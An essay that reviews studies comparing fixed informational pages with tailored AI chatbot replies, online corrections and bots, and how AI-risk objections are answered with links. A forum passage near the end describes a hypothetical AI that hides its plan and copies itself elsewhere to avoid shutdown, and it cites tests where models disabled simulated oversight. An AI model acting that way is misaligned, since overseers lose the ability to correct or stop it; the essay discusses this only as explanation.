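A fixed page gives every reader the same answer, whatever their reason for doubt. Suppose two fathers have each put off vaccinating a daughter against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers. One thinks she doesn't need the vaccine yet, and the other distrusts the company that makes it. A page about side effects would address neither concern. A tailored reply, written to answer the reasons a particular person has given, could address each father's concern and skip what he already accepts, and it might also show him that somebody had listened.

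Fixed pages have advantages too. A page can answer a worry that the father has but didn't mention, and experts can check it once for everyone. Sending a page also takes almost no effort, whereas writing a good tailored reply used to take time and knowledge, which is partly why people started writing FAQs. AI chatbots can now write tailored replies in seconds on almost any subject, so if tailoring matters a great deal, they should do much better than fixed pages.

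### A government page against two chatbots

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, compared the two directly. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were old enough for the HPV vaccine but hadn't had it, as far as the parents knew. Some parents saw no message, some read material on the vaccine from their own country's health authorities, and the rest talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to encourage vaccination. One version of the chatbot used the model's usual style, and the other was more informal and kept each message to three sentences. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), the researchers gave both versions each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, so the replies could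 be tailored from the start.

At the start, parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average. These are the effects on that rating, as values of d, compared with parents who saw no message:

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | None detected | None detected |
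| Chatbot, conversational style | 0.33 | 0.11 | None detected |

The official material raised the rating by 13.5 points at first, and 5.9 points of that gain remained after 45 days. The usual-style chatbot initially raised it by about the same amount, and the conversational one by about 5 points less. Of the two chatbots, only the conversational one still did better than no message at 15 days. This is odd because it had done worst at first, and its remaining effect was so small that it may well be luck.

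Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior author, told Scheffler in *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test". If the trial had left out the official material, the immediate results would have looked like a success for AI.

None of the messages increased the number of parents who said they had vaccinated their child by either follow-up. But the trial was too short to show much about this. Suppose the 5.9-point rise in intention meant that 5.9 more children in every hundred would have the vaccine within the year, spread evenly over the months. By day 45 the difference would be:

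5.9 × 45 / 365 ≈ 0.7 per hundred

That is about two extra children in a group of 300, too few to distinguish from chance. The true effect on behaviour is probably even smaller, because people often don't do what they intend.

One chatbot does seem to have changed what parents did. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* describes a trial in China. It followed 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 for two weeks, according to LSHTM, a London public health school. In the chatbot group, 49% of parents consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of those who got the usual health promotion. They were also almost four times as likely to book or get the vaccine. Yet their willingness to vaccinate changed no more than the other group's. More than 70% were already willing, and the chatbot gave information about costs and where to go, so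 perhaps it mainly helped willing parents act. A fixed page with the same information might have helped them too, but the trial didn't include one.

### How long people read

Unlike visitors to a web page, parents given the official material in the Sehgal trial could not move on for at least three minutes. The material was between 589 and 680 words long, according to *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 930 parents. Parents spent nearly four minutes on it on average, and 265 of the 271 who received it said they had read it carefully. On Skeptical Science, the median visitor spent one minute. So the trial shows what a good page can do for people who read it, but many people who open a page don't read it.

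A chatbot might hold people's attention better than a page. Parents had to spend at least three minutes with the chatbots too, but they spent just over five minutes with the usual-style one and found it more empathetic than the page. But they rated both chatbots less effective than the page, and more parents in the chatbot groups failed to finish the session.

In an earlier trial by Xu and colleagues, a conversation with an AI chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by about 4 points more than a CDC brochure did. The difference may be due to the extra time parents spent with the chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure, but spent an average of twelve with the chatbot.

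The advantage was less clear in the later version of the trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, which had 7,368 participants. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and the brochure by 8.0. For daughters, the figures were 7.7 and 5.5. Neither difference between the AI and the brochure was statistically significant. The AI produced more rises of over 30 points, though the researchers only looked for this after the trial. If that result is reliable, tailoring may have helped a few parents a great deal even though the averages were similar, perhaps because the brochure left out their particular worry.

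### What changed conspiracy believers' minds

Much of the optimism about AI dialogues comes from a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They found that talking with an AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they had named themselves, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The result was surprising because many psychologists had thought such beliefs meet emotional or social needs and hardly respond to evidence.

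In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why it worked. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI summarised the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. They then talked with the AI, which argued against the belief, and rated the sentence again. For instance, someone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax because the flag seems to wave might learn that the flag had a rod along its top edge.

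In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Inform only | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants heard that this was a debate | 11.9 |
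| Open aim | Participants heard that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No facts | The AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It was about as friendly as in the standard dialogue, so friendliness can't explain much of that dialogue's success. But the instruction removed sources, precise details and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

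The other versions may have made some difference that the researchers missed. Each comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so announcing the aim to persuade could have reduced the effect by a few points. In the debate version, the researchers changed only what they told participants about the exchange. They didn't tell the AI to be rude, so the result doesn't justify being rude to opponents.

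The second experiment, with 903 people, tested the effect of the conversation itself. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and by 1.4 in a control group that chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The Skeptical Science test had no such comparison. Belief fell little in the control group, so regression to the mean could account for only about a point of the fall in the other groups. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it after a dialogue and 17% after a single message, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

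Deference to AI doesn't fully explain why people changed their minds. Those who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even people with fairly low trust moved about 11 points further than the control group. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much. That is encouraging for people who write their own replies to objections, if they can find the evidence.

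### Is tailoring necessary?

The vaccine trial seems to show that a fixed page is as good as a conversation, while the conspiracy experiments seem to show that tailored argument is unusually powerful. The two results fit together once we see what each team compared. These are the immediate effects, as values of d against the control group:

| | HPV vaccination | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
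| Fixed page | 0.53 | Not tested |
| One tailored message | Not tested | 0.69 |
| Tailored dialogue | 0.48 or 0.33 | 0.88 |

The columns shouldn't be compared with each other, because the teams measured different things and calculated d differently. Nobody in the conspiracy experiments read a general page about their theory. Replacing the back-and-forth with a single message reduced the effect only slightly, by perhaps a fifth, but that message still answered the person's own reasons. So the experiments show that most of the effect doesn't require a conversation, but not whether it requires tailoring.

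Researchers could test whether tailoring matters by giving some believers a tailored message, some a good fixed page on the same theory, and some a message the AI had written for a different believer. If the messages written for someone else worked as well as the tailored ones, the effect would come from the facts, and tailoring would add nothing.

Until someone runs that experiment, the most likely explanation is that facts account for most of the persuasion in both cases, and that tailoring helps mainly by picking the right ones. A fixed page can work without tailoring if most readers have the same few worries. Sehgal and colleagues asked parents about 13 possible reasons for hesitating, and 600 words can deal with the main ones. A believer in a conspiracy theory may rely on a particular photograph or something that happened to a relative, which no page would cover. If so, tailoring should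 help more when people's objections vary widely, as they do about AI risk. Some sceptics doubt that intelligence can keep rising, while others distrust the people who give the warnings.

The amount of information may also matter, up to a point. The conversational vaccine chatbot, which did worst, wrote only 373 words per parent, far fewer than the official material contained. The short replies in the conspiracy experiment totaled 588 words and worked as well as replies totaling twice that.

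In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and elite competitive debaters tried to change people's views on British policy questions. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and about 51 words a message, or some 330 words a conversation, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These studies differ in too many ways to establish a minimum length, but they suggest that a few hundred words can be too few and that a thousand may be more than necessary.

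The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical 54-word reply. A person answering an objection by hand therefore lacks facts and time more than rhetorical skill. A collection of good entries could supply the facts if the person uses it to write a reply instead of just sending the link.

A persuasive reply can still be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Experts can check a fixed page before anyone reads it, but a chatbot writes something new each time. The vaccine chatbots were mostly accurate. A clinician who reviewed 50 of the replies in the Sehgal trial found no errors. In the larger brochure trial, another AI checked 15,559 claims and marked 0.4% of them, about 60, as medically inaccurate. Nobody could run this kind of check on a chatbot's claim that AI will cause human extinction.

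### Rebuttals that people have already dismissed

In the second conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants before the dialogues whether the arguments they had heard against their belief were "weak or unconvincing". The more strongly people agreed, the less their belief changed. The effect was 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation of agreement, so the belief of someone one standard deviation more dismissive than average would still have changed by nearly 10 points.

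Bad rebuttals may make people less receptive to good ones. Someone who has read three weak pages on a question may reasonably assume that the fourth will be weak too. If so, a careless entry makes it harder for others to answer that person well later, and publishers should delete their worst entries even if nobody has time to replace them.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers tested about a dozen such relationships after the fact, and this one had a p-value of 0.017, which is easy to get by luck in that many attempts. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.84, meaning the data were slightly more probable if there was no relationship. In the same experiment, women moved more than men, with a p-value of 0.003, but that difference didn't appear in any of the team's three other experiments.

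Even a solid relationship would be hard to interpret, because the question measures people's opinions of the arguments they had heard. Nobody checked whether those arguments were good. A stubborn person may call excellent arguments weak and then also resist the AI. A better test would randomly give some believers a poor rebuttal and others none, and then give everyone a good rebuttal.

There is stronger evidence against a related worry, that hearing many rebuttals hardens people. Participants who said they had often heard counterarguments and argued with people who disagreed changed their views just as much as the others. The data were about twelve times more probable if earlier exposure made no difference than if it did. This is somewhat reassuring, though it relies on participants' memories of that exposure.

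### Correct answers without lasting skill

A chatbot can correct someone's mistake without teaching them to avoid the next one. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this with 67 people in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed these items with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the AI.

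With the AI's help, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. When participants then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, which they increasingly took for real. If half the items were fake, discernment fell by about 31 points, because it then changes by twice as much as accuracy, as it did in the Skeptical Science test.

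Rani and colleagues suggest that the AI may have degraded people's abilities, but their study can't establish that. Every participant used the AI, so there was no comparison with people who judged pictures for a month without it. Participants may also have been tired or bored by the end of the third session. Accuracy at the start of each session, when people were fresh, is a fairer measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore shows no sign that people learned to spot fakes and provides no good evidence that they got worse at it.

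The researchers had told their chatbot to persuade, which is different from teaching. People tended to score better at the start of sessions when the AI had asked them guiding questions, and worse when it had given them the answer immediately. This is only a correlation, and people who were already good at the task may have prompted more questions. But it makes sense that guiding questions would help, because someone who has been led to notice a distorted hand in one picture can look for one in the next.

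Fixed entries have much the same weakness. They also give readers the answer, and in the classroom experiments, readers of refutation texts struggled to apply what they had learned after a delay. Judging pictures is a different skill from judging arguments, but anyone who builds a chatbot to explain a dispute should still test whether its users can handle a new argument once they stop using it.

### Acknowledging the concern first

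JITSUVAX, a European research project that ran from 2021 to 2025, combined a catalogue of rebuttals with tailored conversation. *The Annual Report* (2023) describes how the team collected 2,066 arguments against vaccination from 152 scientific articles and sorted them into 62 themes. Isaak had arranged creationist claims by scientific subject, but JITSUVAX arranged its themes by 11 "attitude roots", or underlying motives such as fear, distrust or religious concern. The project's website has an entry for each theme, with a refutation and a section called "Is there truth in it".

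The project team wrote these entries mainly for doctors and nurses to use in conversation. In an "empathetic refutational interview", as the team calls it, a doctor asks about the patient's concern, acknowledges what is reasonable in it, explains why the mistaken part is wrong, and then gives the facts about the vaccine. *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview* (Holford, 2022) gives the example of a patient who worries that doctors prescribe too many medicines. The doctor can agree that this happens without agreeing that it is true of vaccines.

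Holford, Lewandowsky and colleagues tested these steps in four experiments with 2,545 people, most of whom were negative or undecided about vaccination (*The Empathetic Refutational Interview to Tackle Vaccine Misconceptions*). Participants read an online forum exchange between an opponent of vaccines and a medical professional. When the professional acknowledged the concern first, readers were much more supportive of the refutation. The effects on their willingness to be vaccinated were small. These readers were onlookers, and many shared the opponent's doubts, so the experiments give some support to the idea that such onlookers notice how a speaker treats an opponent.

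*A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) tried the method with real patients in Romania. It assigned 30 family doctors to three groups. One trained in empathetic refutation, one trained in motivational interviewing, and one had no training. Motivational interviewing is an older method in which the doctor draws out the patient's own reasons for change and offers information only with permission, without refuting anything. The doctors then talked with 334 hesitant patients about HPV or flu vaccines.

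Willingness to be vaccinated rose most among patients whose doctors had learned empathetic refutation. But these patients had started out the most negative, so they had more room to improve, and regression to the mean would have raised their scores. After Fasce and colleagues adjusted for this, they were still about half a standard deviation more willing than patients of untrained doctors, but their general attitudes to vaccines were not clearly better. Vaccination bookings rose by 34% with motivational interviewing (p = 0.031) and by 28% with empathetic refutation (p = 0.064). Only the first rise was statistically significant, but the two are too close to suggest that either method is better.

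With about ten doctors in each group, a few very good communicators could have skewed the results. The doctors also had some say in whom they approached, and one who had trained in empathetic refutation admitted, "I have also chosen who to talk to". In *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* (Holford, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a shorter, one-hour training in the method made British health workers more confident about discussing vaccines, but an ordinary communication class did so about equally well.

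In Romania, motivational interviewing worked about as well without any refutation, so the refutations in the catalogue may not have been essential. That seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where the effect depended on facts rather than friendliness. But booking an appointment is different from lowering a rating, and a patient may book partly because a doctor they know took the time to talk. Several of the untrained doctors also said their patients were glad of the longer conversation. Costello and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, but didn't ask whether they felt the AI had understood them.

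The JITSUVAX catalogue would need changes before anyone copied it for AI risk. A doctor who privately wonders whether a patient's objection comes from fear can use the thought to be kinder. But if a public page listed the engineer's doubts under a psychological motive, she would have as much reason to resent it as she had with PauseAI's page. The diagnosis would also be less justified than it is for vaccines, since many experts share her doubts. The "Is there truth in it" section would suit AI risk better, because an author who has to fill it in for every objection must look for what the objector is right about.

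## Answering an opponent with a link

Nigel Leck, an Australian software developer, was tired of giving climate sceptics the same answers, so he wrote a Twitter bot called AI_AGW to do it for him. Every five minutes it searched Twitter for hundreds of phrases that sceptics often used, and it replied to those it found with a matching answer from a database and a link to a source. By November 2010, when journalists began writing about it, the bot had posted almost 40,000 tweets, Grist (2010) reported, though some went to people who had heard about it and were testing it for fun.

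The bot's answers resembled the entries on Skeptical Science, which Leck recommended as a source. But unlike people who find that site through Google, the people the bot replied to had just said something in public, and a stranger had contradicted them in front of their followers.

### A bot that argued about the climate

GOOD magazine recorded one exchange in which someone tweeted that warming and cooling are part of a natural cycle. The bot replied, "Ancient natural cycles r irrelevant 4 attributing recent global warming 2 humans", and linked to a reference. Tweets were limited to 140 characters, so the reply had no room to explain why past cycles were irrelevant, and anyone who didn't open the link saw only a contradiction.

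The bot also couldn't detect sarcasm, according to Welsh (2010) in *Chatbot Debates Climate Change Deniers on Twitter so You Don't Have to*. It answered people who were joking about the cold, and others who were dismayed that their new representatives didn't believe in climate change. Leck tried to apologise to them and put them on a list of people the bot should leave alone. Someone who posts links by hand can make the same mistake by reacting to a familiar phrase without reading the rest of the comment.

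Some of the bot's arguments went on for hours or days because the other person didn't know it was a program. Its name contained "AI", but Leck said in a 2019 interview, *Climate Bot Panegyric* (Electronic Book Review), that he had wanted it to be very hard to work out that it was a bot. He particularly enjoyed the night in 2011 when it argued with the well-known British climate sceptic Christopher Monckton. Leck received a few death threats, as well as postcards from people who were sick of arguing with sceptics themselves. He refused several people who asked for the code to use against climate science. Twitter eventually suspended the account.

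Nobody knows whether the bot changed any minds. Leck thought the people who ran out of counterarguments either appealed to God or could not be persuaded by any argument. But he could judge only by their replies, and someone who accepted the bot's answer had little reason to say so.

The bot pleased people who already agreed with it. A writer at Daily Kos (2010), a left-wing American site, found it hilarious and suggested competitions in which programmers would "hunt" conservatives with similar bots. The writer had once pasted stock answers from a file into arguments. Opponents would brush off the answer, become angry, question the motives of the source and then of the writer, and leave with an insult. The writer took this as proof that they were repeating lines without thinking, but people may well react that way when they can tell that someone is pasting stock answers.

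### What people shared after a stranger corrected them

In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) used bots to study what people do after being corrected. They identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. One story claimed that Donald Trump, as a landlord, had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog.

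*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) gives more details of what appears to be the same experiment. About three-quarters of the users seemed to be conservative, judging by the accounts they followed. The researchers created twelve accounts with American men's names, half of them presented as Democrats and half as Republicans. They bought each account 1,000 followers and had it retweet politicians and news outlets to make it look real.

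The accounts then replied publicly to the false stories with a canned but gentle message and a link to Snopes. A typical reply said that the sender was uncertain about the article, that it might not be true, and that Snopes had called the headline false. Twitter's security measures interfered, so only 1,456 corrections arrived. The researchers randomly chose the day each person would be corrected, so that people who had just received a correction could be compared with similar people who had not yet received one.

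Over the next 24 hours, corrected users retweeted slightly worse material. Its news sources were about 1% lower in quality, its partisan slant was just over 1% greater, and its language was about 3% more toxic, according to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*. The tweets these users wrote themselves didn't get worse.

These changes are small and cover a single day, but they are discouraging. The corrections were polite, accurate and well sourced, so the researchers might reasonably have hoped for a small improvement.

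### Why this doesn't contradict the laboratory results

In most laboratory experiments, including most of the vaccine experiments, corrections lower belief in the false claim. Mosleh and colleagues instead measured the quality of what people shared after being corrected. Suppose a man shares the story about the therapy dog, opens the Snopes link and accepts that the story is false. He feels foolish in front of his followers and spends the evening retweeting angry articles from partisan sites without looking at them closely. A laboratory experiment would probably detect only that his belief about the dog had become more accurate, while the Twitter experiment could detect only that the quality of what he shared had fallen.

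David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested an explanation along these lines. People spend time writing their own tweets but retweet quickly, so if embarrassment distracted them from accuracy, the quality of their retweets should fall most. The effect was also slightly larger when the corrector seemed to belong to the person's own party, so dislike of the other party doesn't easily explain it. Rand's explanation is plausible, but the experiment tracked what people posted and didn't measure how they felt.

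The participants also differed. People in a laboratory experiment have agreed to take part and usually read the correction in private. Everyone in the Twitter experiment had recently shared a false political story, and the correction appeared where their followers could see it.

A much larger study has since found no overall harm, though it looked only at posts that people wrote themselves. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, examined Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write for posts on X, as Twitter is now called. They followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. For comparison, they used posts for which volunteers had proposed a note that X never displayed. The method compares the change in the two groups:

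effect = (corrected accounts after / before) ÷ (comparison accounts after / before) − 1

For example, if corrected accounts went from 50 posts a week to 55 and comparison accounts stayed at 50, the effect would be 10%. The estimated effect of a first note on the number of posts was −0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to +2.6%. Chuai and colleagues also found no clear overall change in how many misleading posts people wrote.

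The exception was the quarter of accounts that an AI model rated as having posted the most misleading material beforehand. After a note, they wrote 10.2% more posts than the comparison accounts. They also wrote more misleading posts, by an estimated 8.3%, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The misleading share of their posts didn't detectably change, so they may simply have been posting more of everything.

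This fits the 2021 experiment, which also found no change in people's own tweets. But Chuai and colleagues didn't count retweets, so their study can't confirm or refute the earlier experiment's main finding. A note under a post may also feel less personal than a reply from an opponent.

### Most corrections get no reply

Mosleh and colleagues looked at later sharing partly because so few people answer a correction. Martel and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter users ignored 73% of corrections. The proportion seems to be even higher for false claims about COVID vaccines. In *Corrective or Backfire*, He, Ma and colleagues (2024) found about 255,000 replies that disputed such claims, of which only about 35,000 (14%) received a reply.

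Of the 55,549 responses, 43% sided with the false claim, 37% sided with the correction and 20% took neither side. He and his colleagues say that a correction "backfired" if it drew responses siding with the false claim and none siding with the correction. This isn't a backfire effect in the usual sense, because someone who repeats a belief they already held may not believe it any more strongly. Many of the responses may also have come from onlookers, since anyone could join in.

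Corrections that drew agreement were less blunt about calling the claim false than those that drew disagreement. They were also about 5% more polite on average, and links to credible sources were about 8% more common in them. These are only correlations, so politeness and evidence may have persuaded people, or users may write more politely and carefully in conversations that are already going well.

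Martel and colleagues tested whether people were more likely to respond to a correction if the account sending it had been friendly first. The day before the correction, their accounts followed half of the people and liked three of each person's tweets. Among people who seemed to share the account's politics, this raised the chance of a response by 6.6 percentage points. Most of the additional responses were hostile, although the experiment was too small to show that friendliness increased hostile responses more than favourable ones. When the account belonged to the other party, 18% of corrections failed to arrive after the friendly approach, compared with 4.5% without it, probably because many people blocked the account after it followed them.

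A reply is therefore a poor measure of success, but it at least gives the sender a chance to learn what the other person thinks. Senders had no such chance with the 86% of corrections that received no reply.

### Tone, links and onlookers

Tone seems to affect what people think of a correction more than whether they accept it. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) showed people news headlines until they said they would share a false one. The 1,589 who did so then imagined receiving a public comment that began either "No way do I believe this article" or "I'm not sure about this article". Some comments said only that Snopes had called the headline false, while others added that the website behind it made up stories on purpose.

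People found the hedged comment more polite and less aggressive, and thought slightly better of its writer. But they were no more likely to say they would reply, and hedging made no clear difference to how far they accepted the correction. The extra explanation made no clear difference either, though it was only a few words about the website and gave no evidence about the story. On average, people came to think the story somewhat less accurate whichever version they read.

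In *Do the right thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) found something similar in an experiment with 610 people. Corrections that offered credible information reduced false beliefs whether their tone was rude, neutral or sympathetic. So a sender who cares only about correcting a false belief may gain little from being polite. But people found the blunt comment more aggressive, which matters if she also wants the other person to keep talking to her.

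A correction may benefit onlookers even when the person corrected ignores it. Chuai and colleagues cite earlier research in which displaying a Community Note on a post substantially reduced how often people shared it and made its author more likely to delete it.

X displays a Community Note only if contributors who have previously disagreed with each other find it helpful. An entry on a campaign group's website hasn't passed a test like this. If people who disagree about AI risk had to approve an entry together, they would probably cut the claims that only one side accepts, and an onlooker would have more reason to trust what remained.

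Linking to a source probably helps too. Martel, Mosleh and Rand expected a link to make their corrections more effective, citing earlier work by Vraga and Bode. But all four of their comments included a link, so they couldn't compare comments with and without one. The link was also part of a picture of a tweet, so participants could see that a source existed but couldn't open it.

A link can persuade people who never open it. An onlooker who sees "Snopes" may trust the correction because of the name alone. A link to PauseAI has no such authority with someone who distrusts PauseAI, so its effect depends much more on whether people open the page and find the argument good. None of these experiments measured how many people open a link that an opponent has sent them.

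### What a bare link suggests

The engineer who receives a bare link to PauseAI's page could take it to mean that her objection is an old one, that the sender doesn't want to spend time on her, or that an answer exists and she is welcome to check it. The sender may well intend the last of these.

Hearing that her objection is old could reassure her, since other people have had the same thought. But calling it old can also imply that it has been settled. That implication is reasonable for the claim that the second law of thermodynamics rules out evolution, but much less so for doubts about AI that many researchers share.

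A bare link may seem dismissive because it takes almost no effort, so a person can post one without reading the comment above it. Suppose that half the people who reply to the engineer have read her comment carefully. Suppose also that 10% of the careful readers would post a bare link, compared with 70% of the careless ones. These figures are invented, but with them the chance that someone who posted a bare link had read her comment carefully is:

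(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

So she would be right to think that the sender probably hadn't read what she said, even if this one had. The sender could change her mind with one specific sentence, such as "You say your models have never resisted being switched off, and I think the part about self-preservation explains why later ones might." That would be hard to write without having read what she said.

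The experiments don't show whether recipients reason like this. In the most relevant experiment, hedged wording made a correction seem more polite, but every version included a link. Bare links plausibly make people feel dismissed, and several people quoted earlier complained that the other side brushed them off. But none of these studies compared a bare link with the same link plus a personal sentence.

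A link does have one clear advantage over a typed reply. The engineer can read the whole argument, check its sources and return to it later. If she finds a mistake, she can report it to someone who can fix it for every future reader.

### "Read the Sequences"

Newcomers who raised familiar objections on the forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded sometimes got an even shorter answer, "read the Sequences". Yudkowsky is one of the earliest and best-known writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction. The Sequences are several hundred essays on reasoning, probability, minds and AI, most of which he wrote between 2006 and 2009.

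There is a fair case for the advice. The essays build on one another, and some objections to AI risk rest on assumptions that Yudkowsky discusses at length. A newcomer who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind, for instance, may need more than a paragraph to see why he disagrees. A forum also can't make much progress if its members have to start every discussion from the basics.

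As a reply to a particular objection, "Read the Sequences" is worse than a canned link. A link leads to one entry, which the recipient can read in a few minutes and then accept or dispute. "Read the Sequences" doesn't identify which essay contains the answer, so a newcomer could spend weeks reading without finding it. The sender can also give this reply without knowing whether the answer is there. And if the newcomer reads a hundred essays and still disagrees, someone can always tell them to read the rest. A sender who believes one essay answers the objection could name it and say in a sentence what it argues.

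Even a precise link can fail to address an objection, as happened in one exchange on the forum. A sceptic complained that there was no evidence that advanced AI would be hostile, or as capable as people claimed. Another member replied with links to two entries in Stampy, a volunteer-written FAQ on AI safety. This member then noticed that Stampy did not explain why AI systems would learn the wrong goals by default, but added that Yudkowsky had written plenty about it and that it was easy to find.

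The sceptic answered that he already knew these claims, and that they ignored other ways of building advanced AI. He had asked for evidence and received arguments. Asking him first which arguments he knew might have saved both of them some time. Still, the links gave him specific claims to dispute, and he responded by naming an alternative design, which could have started a better discussion. Today, someone could also answer the same demand with evidence, such as the laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight.

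### When people wanted an answer written for them

Around 2022, the same forum also ran regular threads where beginners could ask anything about AI safety without searching for the answer first. In one, a newcomer raised an objection close to the engineer's, asking why people didn't just follow the rule of never building something they couldn't easily destroy. The newcomer thought an AI could do only what its programmers had put into it, so it would take stark incompetence to build one that resisted being unplugged.

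Another member replied over several messages. He explained that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour, so a system can learn to do things that nobody programmed. When the newcomer asked for an example, he described an AI that wants to maximise Google's profits, realises that its makers would switch it off if they knew its plan, and cooperates until it has copied itself elsewhere.

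The newcomer then explained in their own words that the AI would avoid giving anyone a reason to shut it off until shutting it off no longer worked. This suggests real understanding, which came about because the newcomer could say what was still unclear and the other member could answer it. But the exchange was friendly and the newcomer had come to learn, so it doesn't show that the same approach would work on a committed opponent.

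Replies written from memory can also be wrong. In the same thread, one member said that the community had mostly given up on containing AI systems and stopped discussing it. Another objected that most people agreed containment wouldn't work for long, but not that it was useless for buying time. Linking to a checked entry might have avoided the mistake, though readers of the thread could see the correction directly below it.

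A link is a good answer to someone who has asked for something to read. One member, who worried that some methods for controlling AI might be immoral, asked whether anyone had already discussed this. Someone suggested a topic to search for, and the member soon found the right article and thanked them.

### The volunteers' time

People often send canned links because they are tired. Leck built his bot after repeating himself too often, and the postcards he received suggest that many others felt the same. If a forum depends on a few volunteers to answer every newcomer at length, the volunteers may give up, leaving nobody to give good answers.

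This is a strong argument for writing entries but a weaker one for sending them without comment. Suppose an entry takes three hours to write, about as long as it takes Skeptical Science to revise one, and a full personal reply takes ten minutes. A bare link takes half a minute, and a link with a personal sentence or two takes two minutes. The entry has repaid the time spent on it after this many replies:

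bare link: 180 / (10 − 0.5) ≈ 19

link with a personal sentence: 180 / (10 − 2) ≈ 23

If the volunteers added a personal sentence to each link, they would start saving time only four replies later than with bare links. After a hundred replies, they would have spent 230 minutes with bare links, 380 with personal sentences and 1,000 with full replies. So with personal sentences they could avoid most of the work and still show each person that somebody had read their comment.

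The beginners' threads also reduced the work because the organisers planned to reuse good answers in Stampy. A volunteer who wrote a careful reply to one person was also drafting an entry for others with the same question, and had already seen which parts confused a reader.

Volunteers can also leave a comment for someone with more patience to answer. The risk is that nobody will, and in the vaccine debates a denier did the most damage to onlookers' attitudes when nobody answered. But on a busy forum somebody else usually replies, so a tired volunteer who would otherwise post "read the Sequences" can skip the comment.

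## AI risk FAQs and the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Stampy, the FAQ that a forum member linked to when a sceptic asked for evidence, had several predecessors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published early FAQs on the dangers of advanced AI, and Alexander wrote a *Superintelligence FAQ* in 2016. A single-author FAQ stays current only as long as its author keeps revising it. *What are some other introductions to AI safety?*, a page on AISafety.info by the team behind Stampy, says that some older introductions could use an update. It gives the example of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which has little on the deep learning systems that companies now build.

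Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started Stampy so that many people could share the work of answering questions. The name comes from a thought experiment about an AI that tries to collect as many postage stamps as possible. After some people told the volunteers that a mascot would put off serious readers, the volunteers published the same answers on a plainer site, now called AISafety.info. PauseAI's much smaller page has six entries and refers readers to AISafety.info for other objections.

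### Who writes AISafety.info

AISafety.info had published 280 answers by October 2023 and had hundreds more in draft, according to its *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. In 2025 it put the number at just over 300, so it seems to have added few answers in between, though it also wrote a new series of introductory articles.

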